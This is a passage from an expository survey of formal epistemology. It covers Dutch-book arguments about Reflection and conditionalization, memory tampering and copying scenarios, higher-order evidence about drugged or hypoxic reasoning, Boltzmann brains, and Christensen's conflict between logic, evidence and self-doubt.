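If clock A is right, then at 11:30 he will be left with three equally likely combinations of accurate clock and coin result. Only one includes heads, so his credence in heads will be 1/3. If clock B is right, the light will tell him nothing, and his credence will be 1/2. He thinks each clock equally likely to be right, so early in the evening he can work out that his expected credence in heads at 11:30 is:

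1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12

His present credence is 1/2. He expects it to fall, although he will forget nothing and reason perfectly well.

A bookie can exploit the difference. Early in the evening he sells the prisoner a ticket that pays $12 if the coin landed heads, along with an even-money bet of $1 that clock A is right. At 11:30 he buys the ticket back.

| | Clock A is right | Clock B is right |
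|---|---|---|
| Price of the ticket in the evening | $6 | $6 |
| Price the prisoner accepts at 11:30 | $4 | $6 |
| Side bet | +$1 | −$1 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

To do this, the bookie must know when it is 11:30, which the prisoner doesn't. If the prisoner knew the bookie's schedule, he could infer the time from the offer. He would then realize that the light had to be on however the coin landed, return to a credence of 1/2 in heads, and refuse to sell for less than $6. He loses money because the bookie knows the time and he doesn't, and this is no more a sign of irrationality than losing a bet to someone who has seen the result.

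### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt in order to keep the argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection. You are incoherent if you believe both a claim and its negation, and self-doubting if you only suspect yourself of such a mistake. A self-doubter must be wrong about something, since either the suspicion or one of the other beliefs is false, but the suspicion may be well founded.

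To tell the two apart, Briggs takes the bets that your actual beliefs would lead you to make and asks how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where you had different beliefs. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money in all of them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will slip you LSQ tonight. You sell the bookie the $100 flying ticket for $1, on the condition that the deal is off unless you become 99% confident that you can fly. You also bet $49 at even odds that you will become that confident. If you do, you buy the ticket back for $99, losing $98 on it, and win $49 on the bet. If you don't, the ticket deal is off and you lose the $49 bet. You lose $49 overall in both cases.

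Suppose nobody drugs you, and you make the first two bets but never buy the ticket back. Those two bets would have earned you $50 in a world where somebody had drugged you. They don't lose money in every world, so they reveal only self-doubt. In Ruth's case, Briggs assumes that she can't be mistaken about her test result and therefore considers only worlds with the result she actually gets. Her bets lose money in all of those worlds, so her plan is incoherent.

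Briggs replaces Reflection with a qualified principle. You should follow Reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that your evidence will be true. LSQ, Persi and foreseen forgetting all violate this condition. For everyone else, Briggs offers a formula called Distorted Reflection:

Cr₁(A | Cr₂(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect a future credence of r to exceed what your evidence will support. In Persi's case, r is 1 and D is 0.05, so subtracting D from r gives the correct answer, 0.95. With LSQ, subtracting D removes the drug's whole effect, so you keep your present opinion about flying. The formula follows from the laws of probability, so it always holds, but you can't use it unless you know how far your future judgment will be off.

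Even the qualified principle doesn't apply to the prisoner. Its derivation assumes that the things you might learn are mutually exclusive, but the things he might learn about the clocks, the light and the coin overlap because he doesn't know when he will learn them.

Briggs thinks that people threatened with undetectable memory wipes in Shangri-La ought to doubt themselves. So expecting to change your mind without new evidence is not incoherent, even if actually doing so is. The impossibility argument is about agents exposed to tampering, and these agents may have nothing worse than justified self-doubt until someone tampers with them.

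### What does the bookie have to know?

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla agrees that the argument for Reflection fails but rejects Briggs's test, using an objection from Anna Mahtani. Suppose you also know that tomorrow you will be certain, and right, about how confident you are that you can fly. Your later credence then counts as evidence, like Ruth's test result, so Briggs's test considers only worlds where you have that credence. Your bets lose $49 in all of them, so you count as incoherent under the test, even though all you have done is sensibly foresee that somebody might drug you.

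Rescorla thinks the real difference is what the bookie has to know. Van Fraassen's bookie makes his last offer only if your later credence has a particular value. If he misjudges it, he may not make the offer, and you may come out ahead. Since nobody can read another person's credences infallibly, your loss isn't guaranteed.

Lewis's bookie seems to have the same problem, because he and Ruth might both misread her test result. Rescorla fixes this by having the bookie offer Ruth the $180 ticket after the test whatever the two of them believe, but the deal is void unless the result really was positive. If she is certain it was negative, she thinks the offer can't cost her anything, and if she is certain it was positive, the price seems fair. She accepts either way, and she loses $21.60 even if they are both wrong.

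No such repair works for Reflection. Rescorla proves that someone who conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability can't suffer a sure loss in situations of this kind, even if she violates Reflection. Suppose she becomes certain that she is now 99% confident that she can fly. If she conditionalizes on this, her actual confidence stays at about 1%, because she never regarded such confidence as evidence that she can fly. She therefore won't pay $99 for the ticket, even though she is mistaken about how confident she is.

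This defense works better for people than for ideal agents. It assumes that you can be wrong about your own credences, and Rescorla allows that highly idealized beings might always know theirs. He grants for the sake of argument that a Dutch book might support a version of Reflection limited to agents who are certain of their perfect self-knowledge, but replies that no such agents exist. An ideally rational agent, however, might well be such an agent. He also leaves open whether the Dutch book argument for conditionalization succeeds and how his results extend to memory loss.

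### Selling your school days

Schwarz applies a simple Dutch book to people who follow evidentialism after being copied. On Monday, a machine starts building a duplicate of you and your surroundings. A bookie sells you a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if you ever attended school. By Saturday the duplicate is awake. If you are now unsure which of the two you are, you no longer know whether you ever went to school, so you sell the ticket back for $0.60 and lose $0.30.

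Here the bookie knows nothing that you don't, and he doesn't even need to be able to tell you from the duplicate. Schwarz assumes that an ideally rational agent who cares only about her own wealth wouldn't knowingly and avoidably make trades that are guaranteed to reduce it. Wanting money isn't incoherent, and both trades maximized your expected gain, so he concludes that the fault must be in your beliefs.

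An evidentialist might answer that losing information always makes people exploitable, and that you have had bad luck. Schwarz replies that nothing forced you to become undecided, because nobody has tampered with your memories and you could have gone on trusting them.

However, the duplicate can trade too. The bookie's Saturday offer is equivalent to selling a bet for $0.40 that pays $1 to anyone who never went to school. If he offers it to both of you, the duplicate wins.

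| What both believe on Saturday | Your total | The duplicate's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided about who is who | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | +$0.30 |
| Certain of being the original | +$0.10 | $0 | +$0.10 |

Schwarz concedes in a note that the bookie may be unable to guarantee a profit, but says his argument requires only that you lose. Your loss is enough if the duplicate's money is irrelevant. But an evidentialist who counts the duplicate's accuracy alongside yours will also want to count its winnings, and becoming undecided then pays better. The betting argument therefore adds little to the accuracy argument, because both depend on whether the duplicate's results matter.

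### Copying yourself to feel better

Bernhard Salow (2018) uses the phrase "intentionally biased inquiry" for arranging your evidence so that it will predictably favor what you would like to believe. Schwarz argues that evidentialists can do this by having themselves copied.

Suppose you find a lump in your neck that might be thyroid cancer or a harmless cyst. Terrified, you have someone build 100 copies of you, all with harmless lumps. If you then divide your credence equally among the 101 people you might be, you should be almost certain that you are a copy and that your lump is harmless. If you initially thought cancer was 50% likely, your credence that you have it falls to 1/202, or about 0.5%.

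Schwarz calls this epistemically indefensible. His premise is that a rational person can't foreseeably talk herself out of a well-supported belief just by manipulating her evidence, when the belief is about something she can't control. He doesn't claim that epistemology can judge practical projects in general.

Whether such a scheme works depends on what counts as evidence. The table compares the copying scheme with two others. In one, the experimenter with the three chests puts the treasure in the blue chest if and only if your lump is harmless. In the other, he splits you into 99 people if the lump is harmless and splits your friend Pedro instead if it is not.

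| Scheme | If your evidence is your present inner state | If genuine memories also count as evidence | If you should keep earlier beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies with harmless lumps | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Treasure in the blue chest | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Splitting you or Pedro | Works | Works if people survive splitting | Fails |

A theory can avoid the copying scheme by giving originals more weight than copies, but if the extra weight is fixed, building enough copies overcomes it. Counting genuine memories as evidence stops the scheme altogether, because only the original can remember a childhood. But a theory that counts them this way allows the scheme with the chests, where your credence in Blue rises no matter where the treasure is.

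This kind of self-deception doesn't require a copying machine. Ruth could decide before her test that, if the result is positive, she will take a pill that erases the result, the test and the plan from her memory, returning her to a credence of 0.10 that she is infected. If the result is negative, she will keep the memory and have a credence of about 0.014. Her expected credence is therefore about 0.037, although the plan doesn't affect whether she is infected. She has to forget the plan as well, because otherwise she could infer the result from the gap in her memory.

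An evidentialist can say that Ruth deceives herself when she makes the plan but believes sensibly once she has forgotten it. This reply is reasonable, since a theory of rational belief needn't approve of everything people do to acquire their beliefs. But it doesn't help with the copying case, because there you are reassured even though you still know exactly how and why you arranged to be.

But the copying scheme is less clearly self-deception. You become confident that you are one of the healthy copies, and 100 of the 101 people who believe this are right. You don't become any more confident that the original lump is harmless. If the copies count as your continuations, Schwarz's own rule for people who split would also spread your credence over all of them. So the scheme is a strong reason to reject evidentialism only if the copies are strangers who merely resemble you.

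The splitting scheme is harder to defend, because it changes your belief about a fact that was settled before you fell asleep. If you think the lump is 50% likely to be harmless, you know you will wake up 99% confident that it is, even if you have cancer. Evidentialists who give all the rooms equal weight have to accept this. They can point out that most of the people who might wake up with your memories would be right, but that doesn't make the original lump more likely to be harmless.

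### A fault or a handicap?

When an agent is exploitable, it helps to ask whether she could have had a better disposition. Ruth could have planned to conditionalize. She needed no more information than the bookie had and would have given up nothing by doing so, so her loss shows that her plan was faulty.

The traveler's case is different. Suppose that on the mountain road, a bookie sells him a $95 ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. So that the ticket doesn't reveal the route, the guardians give travelers who come by sea a matching ticket and a false memory of buying it. At the gate, the bookie offers every arrival $55 for a promise to pay $100 if the coin landed heads. The traveler who came by the mountains, now unsure how the coin landed, accepts and ends up $40 poorer, a loss he could have foreseen on the road.

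He could avoid the loss by arriving certain of heads. But after a full reset, he would be just as certain if he had come by sea, and the bookie could then sell him a worthless ticket for $95. An undecided traveler by sea accepts the $55 at the gate and never has to pay. Judged before the toss, being undecided is the better disposition, even though it guarantees a loss to anyone already on the mountain road. The loss shows that the guardians have put the traveler at a disadvantage, not that he copes with it badly.

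Ordinary forgetting falls between these cases. A forgetful person may manage her beliefs as well as she can and still lose money to a bookie with a better memory, but her handicap, unlike the traveler's, is a limit of her own abilities. If an enemy drugs someone with LSQ, she is not to blame, but she is incoherent while the drug lasts.

Dutch books therefore give the impossibility argument less support than they seem to. Schwarz claims only that an ideally rational agent wouldn't *avoidably* accept a sure loss, and after a full reset, no disposition available to the traveler would protect him on both roads. To show that he is not perfectly rational, a defender of the first premise has to argue that losing the information is itself a failure of rationality, regardless of any losses it causes.

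## How far should you trust reasoning that may have been tampered with?

The traveler in Shangri-La reasons well from memories he can't rely on. A drug can instead leave your memories and evidence intact but distort what you infer from them. LSQ plants one belief, but philosophers have also imagined drugs that impair reasoning more generally without the victim noticing.

### A drug in the coffee

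Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines volunteering for an experiment on a drug that impairs logical reasoning. About 80% of people are susceptible, and they almost always get simple puzzles wrong while feeling normal. In a practice question, the experimenters tell him that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell him that the coffee he just drank contained the drug.

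Christensen thinks he should become much less confident of his answer, even if he happens to be immune to the tampering. He would be unreasonable to bet heavily on it. If the question had been about the right dose for a critically ill patient, he would be wrong to write the prescription without asking somebody to check.

What he learned about the coffee is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well he has reasoned. It isn't direct evidence about Ferdinand. A friend who knows all about the coffee but drank none of it can stay certain of the same answer.

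### No better than a coin toss

How much confidence to give up is easiest to work out when the question has only two answers. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, uses the example of a pilot whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. At first her credence that she has enough is 0.5. She reads her gauges, which she knows will strongly support one answer or the other, and correctly concludes that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while everything seems normal. Pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at such calculations. Her oxygen is actually fine, but she has every reason to believe ground control.

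Suppose she treats her own conclusion as she would treat the reading of an instrument. Let p be her credence in "enough fuel" before she thought about the gauges, and r the probability that her method gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. Having concluded "enough", her credence should be:

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If r is 1/2, this reduces to p, because a method no better than a coin toss gives her no information.

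| How often the method is right | Credence if she started at 0.5 | Credence if she started at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.997 |

The top row resembles Christensen's drug case. If his puzzle had offered only two answers, and he had started out undecided, he should now be 80% confident of the one he rejected. Christensen reports that philosophers disagree widely about his original case. Some think he should be at most 20% confident of his answer, some think he should stay fully confident, and others favor a level in between.

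### Setting the reasoning aside

The formula gives sensible results only if the value of r doesn't come from the reasoning in doubt. Suppose the volunteer argues that his answer plainly follows from what the experimenters told him, that susceptible people almost always get such puzzles wrong, and that he must therefore be immune. This argument would raise his credence that he is immune from 20% to near certainty, but the people in the videos argue the same way.

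Christensen points out that the argument isn't circular in either of the usual senses. None of its premises presupposes that the volunteer is immune, and the rules of inference he uses are reliable even if he isn't immune. To explain what is wrong with the argument, Christensen proposes that when you judge how reliable you are, you have to "bracket", or set aside, the reasoning in doubt, at least to some extent. The volunteer may consider the drug's track record, but not his own view about Ferdinand.

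A juror's case shows how bracketing differs from the usual effect of new evidence. She is confident that Jocko committed a murder, because he had a motive and a video appears to show him boasting about it. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the evidence equally well, the evidence no longer favors Jocko, and she can follow it. If she learns instead that somebody has slipped her a drug that distorts her judgment of explanations, the evidence still points to Jocko as strongly as before. Christensen says that she can't give it its due, because she can't trust herself to assess it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* questions this description, because the juror no longer knows how strongly the evidence points to Jocko, and if it doesn't point to him, giving it its due doesn't require any confidence in his guilt.

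Bracketing also affects how beliefs should change over time. On Sunday, a scientist can be confident that if her experiment gives a certain result, her hypothesis is true, whether or not somebody drugs her coffee on Monday morning. If she learns on Monday both that she got the result and that somebody drugged her coffee, she should not be confident of the hypothesis. This appears to violate conditionalization, but Christensen concedes that it may not, since on Monday she also knows what day it is.

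An agent with a perfect memory might hope to avoid the problem by recalling what she thought on Sunday. Christensen rules this out by supposing that the drug also distorts memories of earlier credences. He stresses that the example works even if nobody has interfered with her memory or reasoning, as long as she has evidence that someone might have.

### The case for keeping your answer

Suppose the pilot's gauge readings entail that she has enough fuel. Ground control's message about her oxygen supply adds to her evidence without changing the readings, so her evidence still entails that she has enough. If she should believe whatever her evidence entails, she should still believe this. Anyone who thinks she should become less confident has to find an exception to this rule or accept that the requirements of rationality can conflict.

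Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), argues that making room for doubts about your own reasoning creates a puzzle, because correct rules can then conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reconstructs her case against the obvious solutions. You could add an exception, so that you should believe what your evidence entails unless you have reason to think you are impaired. But you might also have reason to doubt that rule, which would then need its own exception. You could rank the rules instead, but you would need a further rule to decide which applies, and you could doubt that one too.

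Finally, one enormous rule could prescribe the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that nobody could grasp such a rule. She also objects that it would have to be immune to doubt, and if we accept one immune rule, we could just as well let the simple rule about entailment be immune. Bradley has defended the enormous rule against her. The choice between the two rules also needn't be arbitrary, since the enormous rule takes evidence of impairment into account and the simple one ignores it.

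Lasonen-Aarnio can still criticize a pilot who flies on despite signs of impairment. The pilot may believe what her evidence supports, but she is disposed to ignore such signs, and people with that disposition will often ignore real impairment. This explains why she seems reckless without implying that she should change her mind. But on Schwarz's architectural reading, norms of rationality are partly about dispositions, so a bad disposition would also count against her rationality.

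Others defend the pilot's confidence only for ideal agents. Declan Smithies argues that an ideally rational agent always knows what rationality requires of her, so evidence that she has misjudged it can't mislead her. Schwarz also doubts that an ideally rational agent should lose confidence in a complex logical truth when she learns that her reasoning may be unreliable. Christensen replies that even a perfect reasoner could receive strong but misleading evidence that somebody had drugged her, and that she may not ignore it just because she reasons perfectly.

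Expected accuracy supports both sides, depending on whether you evaluate a plan by the results of following it perfectly or of trying to follow it. Suppose the gauge readings determine the answer, and the pilot plans to be certain of whatever answer they support. If she follows this plan perfectly, her Brier loss is 0. If she tries to follow it while hypoxic and gets the answer right half the time, her expected loss is 1/2, whereas keeping her credence at 0.5 would give her a loss of 1/4. In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguished between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Sophie Horowitz objects that if the effects of making a plan matter, the best plan might begin with eating a sandwich before you think, and that isn't a norm of rational belief.

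Horowitz also points out a problem with keeping your answers while admitting that you are probably impaired. Suppose the pilot does twenty yes-or-no calculations at high altitude. If she trusts every answer, she can conclude that she got all twenty right. Someone guessing by coin toss would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing that, so she would infer that the altitude never affected her. This is an absurd way to rule out impairment, because she hasn't checked any of her answers.

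### Returning to earlier priors

Bradley proposes treating suspected impairment like memory loss, by returning to your earlier priors. If you forget that you ate spaghetti last night, you go back to the credence you had before the meal. Likewise, the pilot goes back to the 0.5 she had before calculating. This fits the coin-toss result and explains why somebody who started at 0.8 should return to 0.8 instead of 0.5.

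Her new credence, though, depends on exactly what she goes back to. Schoenfield explains that before the standard Bayesian agent boards the plane, she has already worked out what each possible set of readings would support. If her prior credence in "enough fuel" given these readings was 0.99, returning to that prior and conditionalizing on the readings gives her 0.99 again. She reaches 0.5 only if she also sets the readings aside, or returns to a state in which she hadn't yet worked out what they support.

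Schoenfield also questions a similar proposal by Levinstein, who compares cases like the pilot's to Shangri-La. If the pilot's confidence falls because she has lost information, we should be able to say what information she has lost. She still knows what the gauges show. She may have been confident that the readings supported "enough fuel", but she may never have known it for certain. She may no longer know what her earlier credences were, but it isn't clear that she needed to know them to reason well.

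In *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, Elga (2024) shows that you can't simply readopt your earlier credences. In his version of Shangri-La, a traveler tosses one coin to choose her route and another to decide whether to sing about peace or joy on the way. The guardians may tamper with her memory of the route, but not with her memory of the song. If she goes back to her credences from before the tosses, she will rightly be undecided about the route. But she will also be undecided about the song, even though she clearly remembers singing about peace and has no reason to doubt that memory.

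You can repair the proposal by returning to your earlier credences and then conditionalizing on whatever evidence you still trust. Elga instead starts from your present credences and removes only your trust in the suspect faculty. Your credence in a claim should then be what the adjusted credences imply, given the faculty's output. For example, suppose the two routes were equally likely and the guardians give false memories to only 30% of the people who took the other route. The traveler's memory is then weak evidence, and her credence that she took the route she remembers should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 0.77.

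The two approaches lead to different conclusions when you have no safe earlier opinion to return to. Suppose a psychologist convinces you that you have always underestimated the competence of people with a certain accent (an example Christensen uses for another purpose). You have never had an unbiased opinion of a colleague with that accent, so returning to an old one would preserve the bias.

In a different case, you learn that someone has been putting a reason-distorting drug in your food for years, but not when it began. You may once have reasoned clearly, but you can't tell when. If the drug also falsified your memories of what you used to think, you couldn't return to your old opinions even if you knew the date.

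You can bracket suspect beliefs without knowing when the tampering happened. For example, you can set aside your impressions of the colleague and consider how people with her training usually perform. But you need enough beliefs outside the suspect area to reach an answer, and years of drugged food might leave you very few. You could start from an ur-prior instead, but working out its implications would take a lot of reasoning, which the drug impairs.

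### What is the instrument measuring?

The formula for the pilot treats her reasoning as an instrument. This approach works well for eyesight. If you are 0.5 confident that a wall is red and it looks red, you become more confident. If you then learn that your color vision is no better than chance, you return to 0.5. Both changes follow from conditionalization.

Schoenfield argues that this approach can't work for reasoning when you are unsure what it is rational to believe. Suppose the pilot treats her reasoning as an instrument, and it indicates that the readings support "enough fuel". Her credence that they do rises, then returns to its starting value when she gets the news about hypoxia. She therefore ends up undecided only if her credence started at 0.5.

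People who think hypoxia should lower her confidence usually also think that her opinion about the fuel should follow her opinion about what the evidence supports. She began undecided about what the readings support, so on this view her credence in "enough fuel" given the readings alone should also have been 0.5. But then the readings support "enough fuel" only when combined with the fact that she judged that they do.

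If she has thought this through, she knows that the readings alone support neither answer, so her starting credence that they support "enough fuel" should have been close to zero, not 0.5. She also can't sincerely judge that they support it, so the instrument gives no sensible output. This happens because rationality is both what the instrument measures and the standard for using it.

Schoenfield's solution is to treat the pilot's doubt as a doubt about her own considered opinions, not about rationality. If she were asked before takeoff what such readings would mean and had five seconds to answer, she might have no idea, though with unlimited time she would be confident. Her "instantaneous" credences can therefore differ from her "reflective" ones. When she does the calculation, she learns her reflective credence, which she normally treats as an expert opinion. When she hears the news about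 hypoxia, she learns that this opinion is unreliable for now.

Her reflective credences don't change by conditionalization, because what she would think on reflection depends on the state of her brain. Schoenfield compares them to the opinions you would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. Those opinions would change if somebody moved a newspaper out of reach, even though you had learned nothing.

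She offers this as a sketch of what people do when they doubt their reasoning, not as a theory of ideal rationality. An agent without cognitive limits would presumably have no gap between quick and considered opinions. If the sketch is right, such doubt is a way of coping with a limit that ideal agents don't have, which fits Smithies's view better than Christensen's.

### Checking the checker

In Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, the pilot discovers the danger for herself. She sees on her altimeter that she is at 11,000 feet, remembers that the risk of hypoxia is high at that altitude, and infers that her thinking about the fuel may be unreliable. But if hypoxia impairs reasoning in general, it may have impaired this inference too. If she dismisses her suspicion for that reason, she has no grounds left for distrusting herself, and the altimeter reading again gives her reason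 to be suspicious. She could ask ground control to check her work, but she would still have to understand the reply and decide whether to believe it.

Elga shows that a doubt that seems to undermine itself can be stable. Suppose you swallow a pill from a bottle without reading the label. When you look, the label seems to say "Labelscramble", a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you should conclude that you took the drug, which gives you a reason not to trust them.

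Suppose you take a pill and then seem to read "Labelscramble" on its label, which is the name of a drug that makes your impression of a label random. You don't have to trust that impression to learn from it. You need only compare how likely you would be to have it if you had taken the drug and if you hadn't. Suppose you initially thought there was a 1% chance that the pill was Labelscramble, and that without the drug your impression is random only once in a thousand times and otherwise accurate. Seeming to read "Labelscramble" then multiplies the odds that you took it by 1,000, from 1 to 99 up to about 10 to 1. You should be about 91% confident that you took the drug and hallucinated the word.

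This works because the drug affects only how you read labels, so you can still rely on your background knowledge and your grasp of probability. If you also suspect that somebody mislabeled the bottle or that the drug doesn't work as advertised, you should divide your confidence among those possibilities and conclude that something is wrong, without being sure what.

So the regress need not be a problem when you doubt only some of your reasoning. Christensen argues that rationality requires you to respect strong positive evidence that you are unreliable. The pilot has such evidence about her calculations, unlike someone who merely imagines the possibility of a drug. He doesn't think rationality also requires you to prove that your thinking is reliable without using that thinking, which nobody could do.

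The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elga's earlier argument that doubt about your own reasoning can only be local, because judging yourself unreliable about morality, say, requires enough other beliefs to judge by. But doubt comes in degrees, and if total doubt is impossible, it isn't clear what to say about doubts that fall just short of it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen considers a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to avoid its effects, and says he doesn't know what someone who has taken it should believe.

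### Brains formed by chance

Some theories in cosmology raise a doubt almost this broad. In these theories, the universe is so large that random fluctuations repeatedly produce nearly every possible arrangement of matter, including Boltzmann brains, which are conscious for at least a moment and have apparent memories of lives they never lived. If such a theory is true, the vast majority of beings in your present state of mind are Boltzmann brains.

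Elga, following Dogramaci, sets out the argument in two steps. First, scientific evidence gives you reason to take such a theory seriously. Second, if the theory is true, a principle of indifference like the one for duplicates implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. So if your credence in the theory is 0.3, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should also be about 0.3. You could resist by denying that such brains are conscious, or by holding that your evidence includes real dealings with apples and tables, which such brains never had. But if you accept both steps, you have to distrust your memories of the scientific evidence, and with them your reason for believing the theory.

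The physicist Sean Carroll proposes giving theories that undermine themselves in this way a prior credence of about zero, and the philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar proposal. Elga objects that the proposal would naturally extend to other deceived minds, such as simulated people. Suppose we built a machine that would create vast numbers of these minds if and only if a nuclear war began. If we could rule out from the start that so many deceived minds will ever exist, we could infer something unbelievable, either that there will be no nuclear war or that every attempt to build the machine will mysteriously fail.

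Dogramaci argues that you can accept the theory that predicts Boltzmann brains and still be confident that you are human. If you learn that you have probably taken a drug that makes people hallucinate apples, you should doubt that the apple in front of you is real, because your evidence about the drug doesn't depend on the apple. But your evidence for Boltzmann brains comes entirely from ordinary science, so it can't give you a reason to reject ordinary science.

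Elga agrees that you shouldn't become confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. But as with the pill bottle, you might still have to conclude that something is badly wrong. Perhaps you are in a simulation or hallucinating, or perhaps modern physics is completely mistaken. This conclusion may be stable, but it seems almost as crazy as the one Dogramaci wanted to avoid.

Bracketing doesn't settle what to believe here either. To apply it, you would have to set aside nearly everything you think you know about the world, including almost all your memories. Elga isn't sure that there is any fact about what your credences would then be. He writes of what his own rule implies, "I have no idea, and maybe nothing." The pilot can set aside her fuel calculation and still know a great deal about pilots, gauges and oxygen, but someone who takes Boltzmann brains seriously has almost nothing comparable left.

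### Reasoning takes time

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that philosophers who consider such doubts often cheat. They suspend belief in the world around them, work through some arguments, fetch a coffee and carry on. But if you seriously doubt the external world, you should also doubt the past, including the last few seconds. You then have no reason to believe that you reasoned your way to your current thoughts, or that you remembered to carry a digit in a calculation.

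Tampering with memory is hard to separate from tampering with reasoning, because a long calculation depends on remembering its earlier steps. Someone who alters your memory between steps can corrupt your conclusion without impairing your ability to carry out any single step.

Susanna Rinard uses the same connection against skepticism. If doubting the external world leads you to doubt all complex reasoning, the doubt also undermines the arguments for skepticism. Godfrey-Smith accepts the connection but doesn't think it restores our ordinary beliefs. He makes the same complaint about Carroll's treatment of Boltzmann brains. If physics makes such brains likely, many of them will be going through Carroll's reassuring argument, and they will be wrong. Godfrey-Smith doesn't take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation, because our ordinary picture of the world gives us little reason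 to expect so many deceived minds. But he thinks we get stuck if we set that picture aside and try to reason our way back to it.

You can't rationally reach total self-distrust and then hold it for the reasons that led you there, because those reasons would have to include an observation, a memory or an inference that you trust more than the rest. Becoming undecided about everything wouldn't amount to total self-distrust either. If exactly one of three chests contains the treasure, you can't coherently give each chest a credence of 1/2, and noticing this takes some reasoning.

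If you distrust all your reasoning, you must also distrust the reasoning that led you to do so. That isn't evidence that your mind is sound, though. A drug that ruined all your reasoning would also ruin your ability to follow the argument against believing that you had taken it.

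## Can an agent be left with no fully rational belief to hold?

So far, the doubts about perfect rationality have arisen because someone or something interferes with the agent, or might. Christensen (2007) argues in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that even a flawless reasoner free from interference falls short of some ideal, because she can't completely rule out that her thinking has gone wrong.

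### Three ideals that clash

Suppose a flawless agent has proved a complicated theorem of logic, T. Let M be the claim that T is false and that she believes it only because of a cognitive mistake. Christensen considers three ideals:

- **Logic.** Her credences obey the laws of probability, which give every logical truth a credence of 1.
- **Evidence.** Her beliefs match her evidence, at least on matters that logic doesn't settle.
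- **Integration.** Her beliefs on a question reflect how reliable she thinks her thinking about it is.

Logic requires her to be certain of T. But her evidence can't make her certain that her mind works properly, because that is a question about the world. Her evidence may even suggest that her mind is impaired, for instance if a colleague tells her that somebody has put a reason-distorting drug in her coffee. If she doubts her logical thinking, Integration requires her to give M some credence. M implies that T is false, so if her credence in M is 0.01, her credence in T can be at most 0.99, which is less than the certainty Logic requires.

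She can satisfy any two of these ideals, but not all three. If she stays certain of T and admits that her thinking may be faulty, she violates Integration. If she dismisses that possibility, she violates Evidence.

Doubting T also affects her other beliefs. Suppose her credence that T is false is 0.01 and her credence that it will rain is 0.6. Since T can't be false, "T is false or it will rain" is logically equivalent to "it will rain", so her credence in it should be 0.6. But the two halves of the claim can't both be true, so her credence in the whole claim should also equal the sum of her credences in the halves, which is 0.61.

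Her proof of T doesn't entitle her to be certain that she made no mistake, even if it is also a proof that M is false. Arguing that it does is no better than the coffee drinker's argument that his own answer proved him immune to the drug.

Perhaps a flawless agent would instead be certain that she is flawless. But she can't tell from a spotless record that she isn't making her first mistake now, or from a feeling of perfect clarity, since some impairments can't be noticed by the person who has them. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out that an agent who doubts her own coherence will accept losing bets. If she is 99% sure that she is coherent, for example, she will agree to pay $1 if she is and receive $99 if she isn't. If she is coherent, a bookie who knows her credences is sure to win the dollar. Christensen answers that the bookie wins only because he knows a fact about her that she doesn't.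 The prisoner with two clocks lost money for the same reason.

Christensen's version of Murphy's Law is that if you may have made a mistake about a logical truth T, your belief about T already falls short of some ideal. You either ignore the possible mistake by being certain of T or violate logic by being uncertain.

### Why keep all three?

Christensen thinks that all three rules remain ideals even though they conflict, just as simplicity and fit with the data both remain virtues of a scientific theory when no theory has the most of both. More coherent credences are better, other things being equal, but other things aren't equal if you can become coherent only by believing that you are logically infallible.

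Christensen suspects it is mostly a verbal question whether an agent who strikes the best possible balance is ideally rational. If "ideally rational" means having the best beliefs possible given your evidence, the agent qualifies, and an ideally rational agent can be incoherent. If it means satisfying every ideal, she doesn't, and perhaps only an omniscient being could.

The conflict is a problem for Bayesian theories. A coherent agent assigns T probability 1 given any evidence, so conditionalization can't describe how news about a drug should affect her confidence in T. Christensen still thinks coherent model agents are useful for studying how logic constrains belief, provided we don't call them ideally rational.

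### Can evidence mislead you about rationality?

Michael Titelbaum thinks that misleading evidence cannot make it rational to deny certain truths. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, he defends the Fixed Point Thesis, which says that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality. The thesis covers only requirements that you can know a priori, meaning without relying on experience. If, for example, you misread a requirement scribbled on a napkin, your false belief about it may be perfectly rational.

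He argues for the thesis on the grounds that epistemic akrasia is irrational. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while thinking it irrational to believe it. Suppose rationality requires you to believe a claim, but you mistakenly think rationality forbids it. If you believe the claim, you are akratic, and if you don't, you violate the requirement. So if akrasia is always irrational, you can't be fully rational while you hold the mistaken view.

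For the flawless agent, this would mean that if rationality requires certainty in T, no evidence could make it rational for her to deny that it does. Titelbaum also thinks you can't simply drop the requirement to be certain of logical truths. Suppose an agent's credence that Socrates is mortal if all humans are is only 0.95. She could then be up to 0.05 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. A theory that permits this no longer captures ordinary consistency.

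Christensen replies in *Epistemic Akrasia* that whether an agent reasons well about logic depends on what happens in the world, even though the truths of logic don't. This is a good reply to the claim that a priori truths are automatically safe from doubt, but it doesn't answer Titelbaum's point about consistency.

### Does an ideal agent need proofs?

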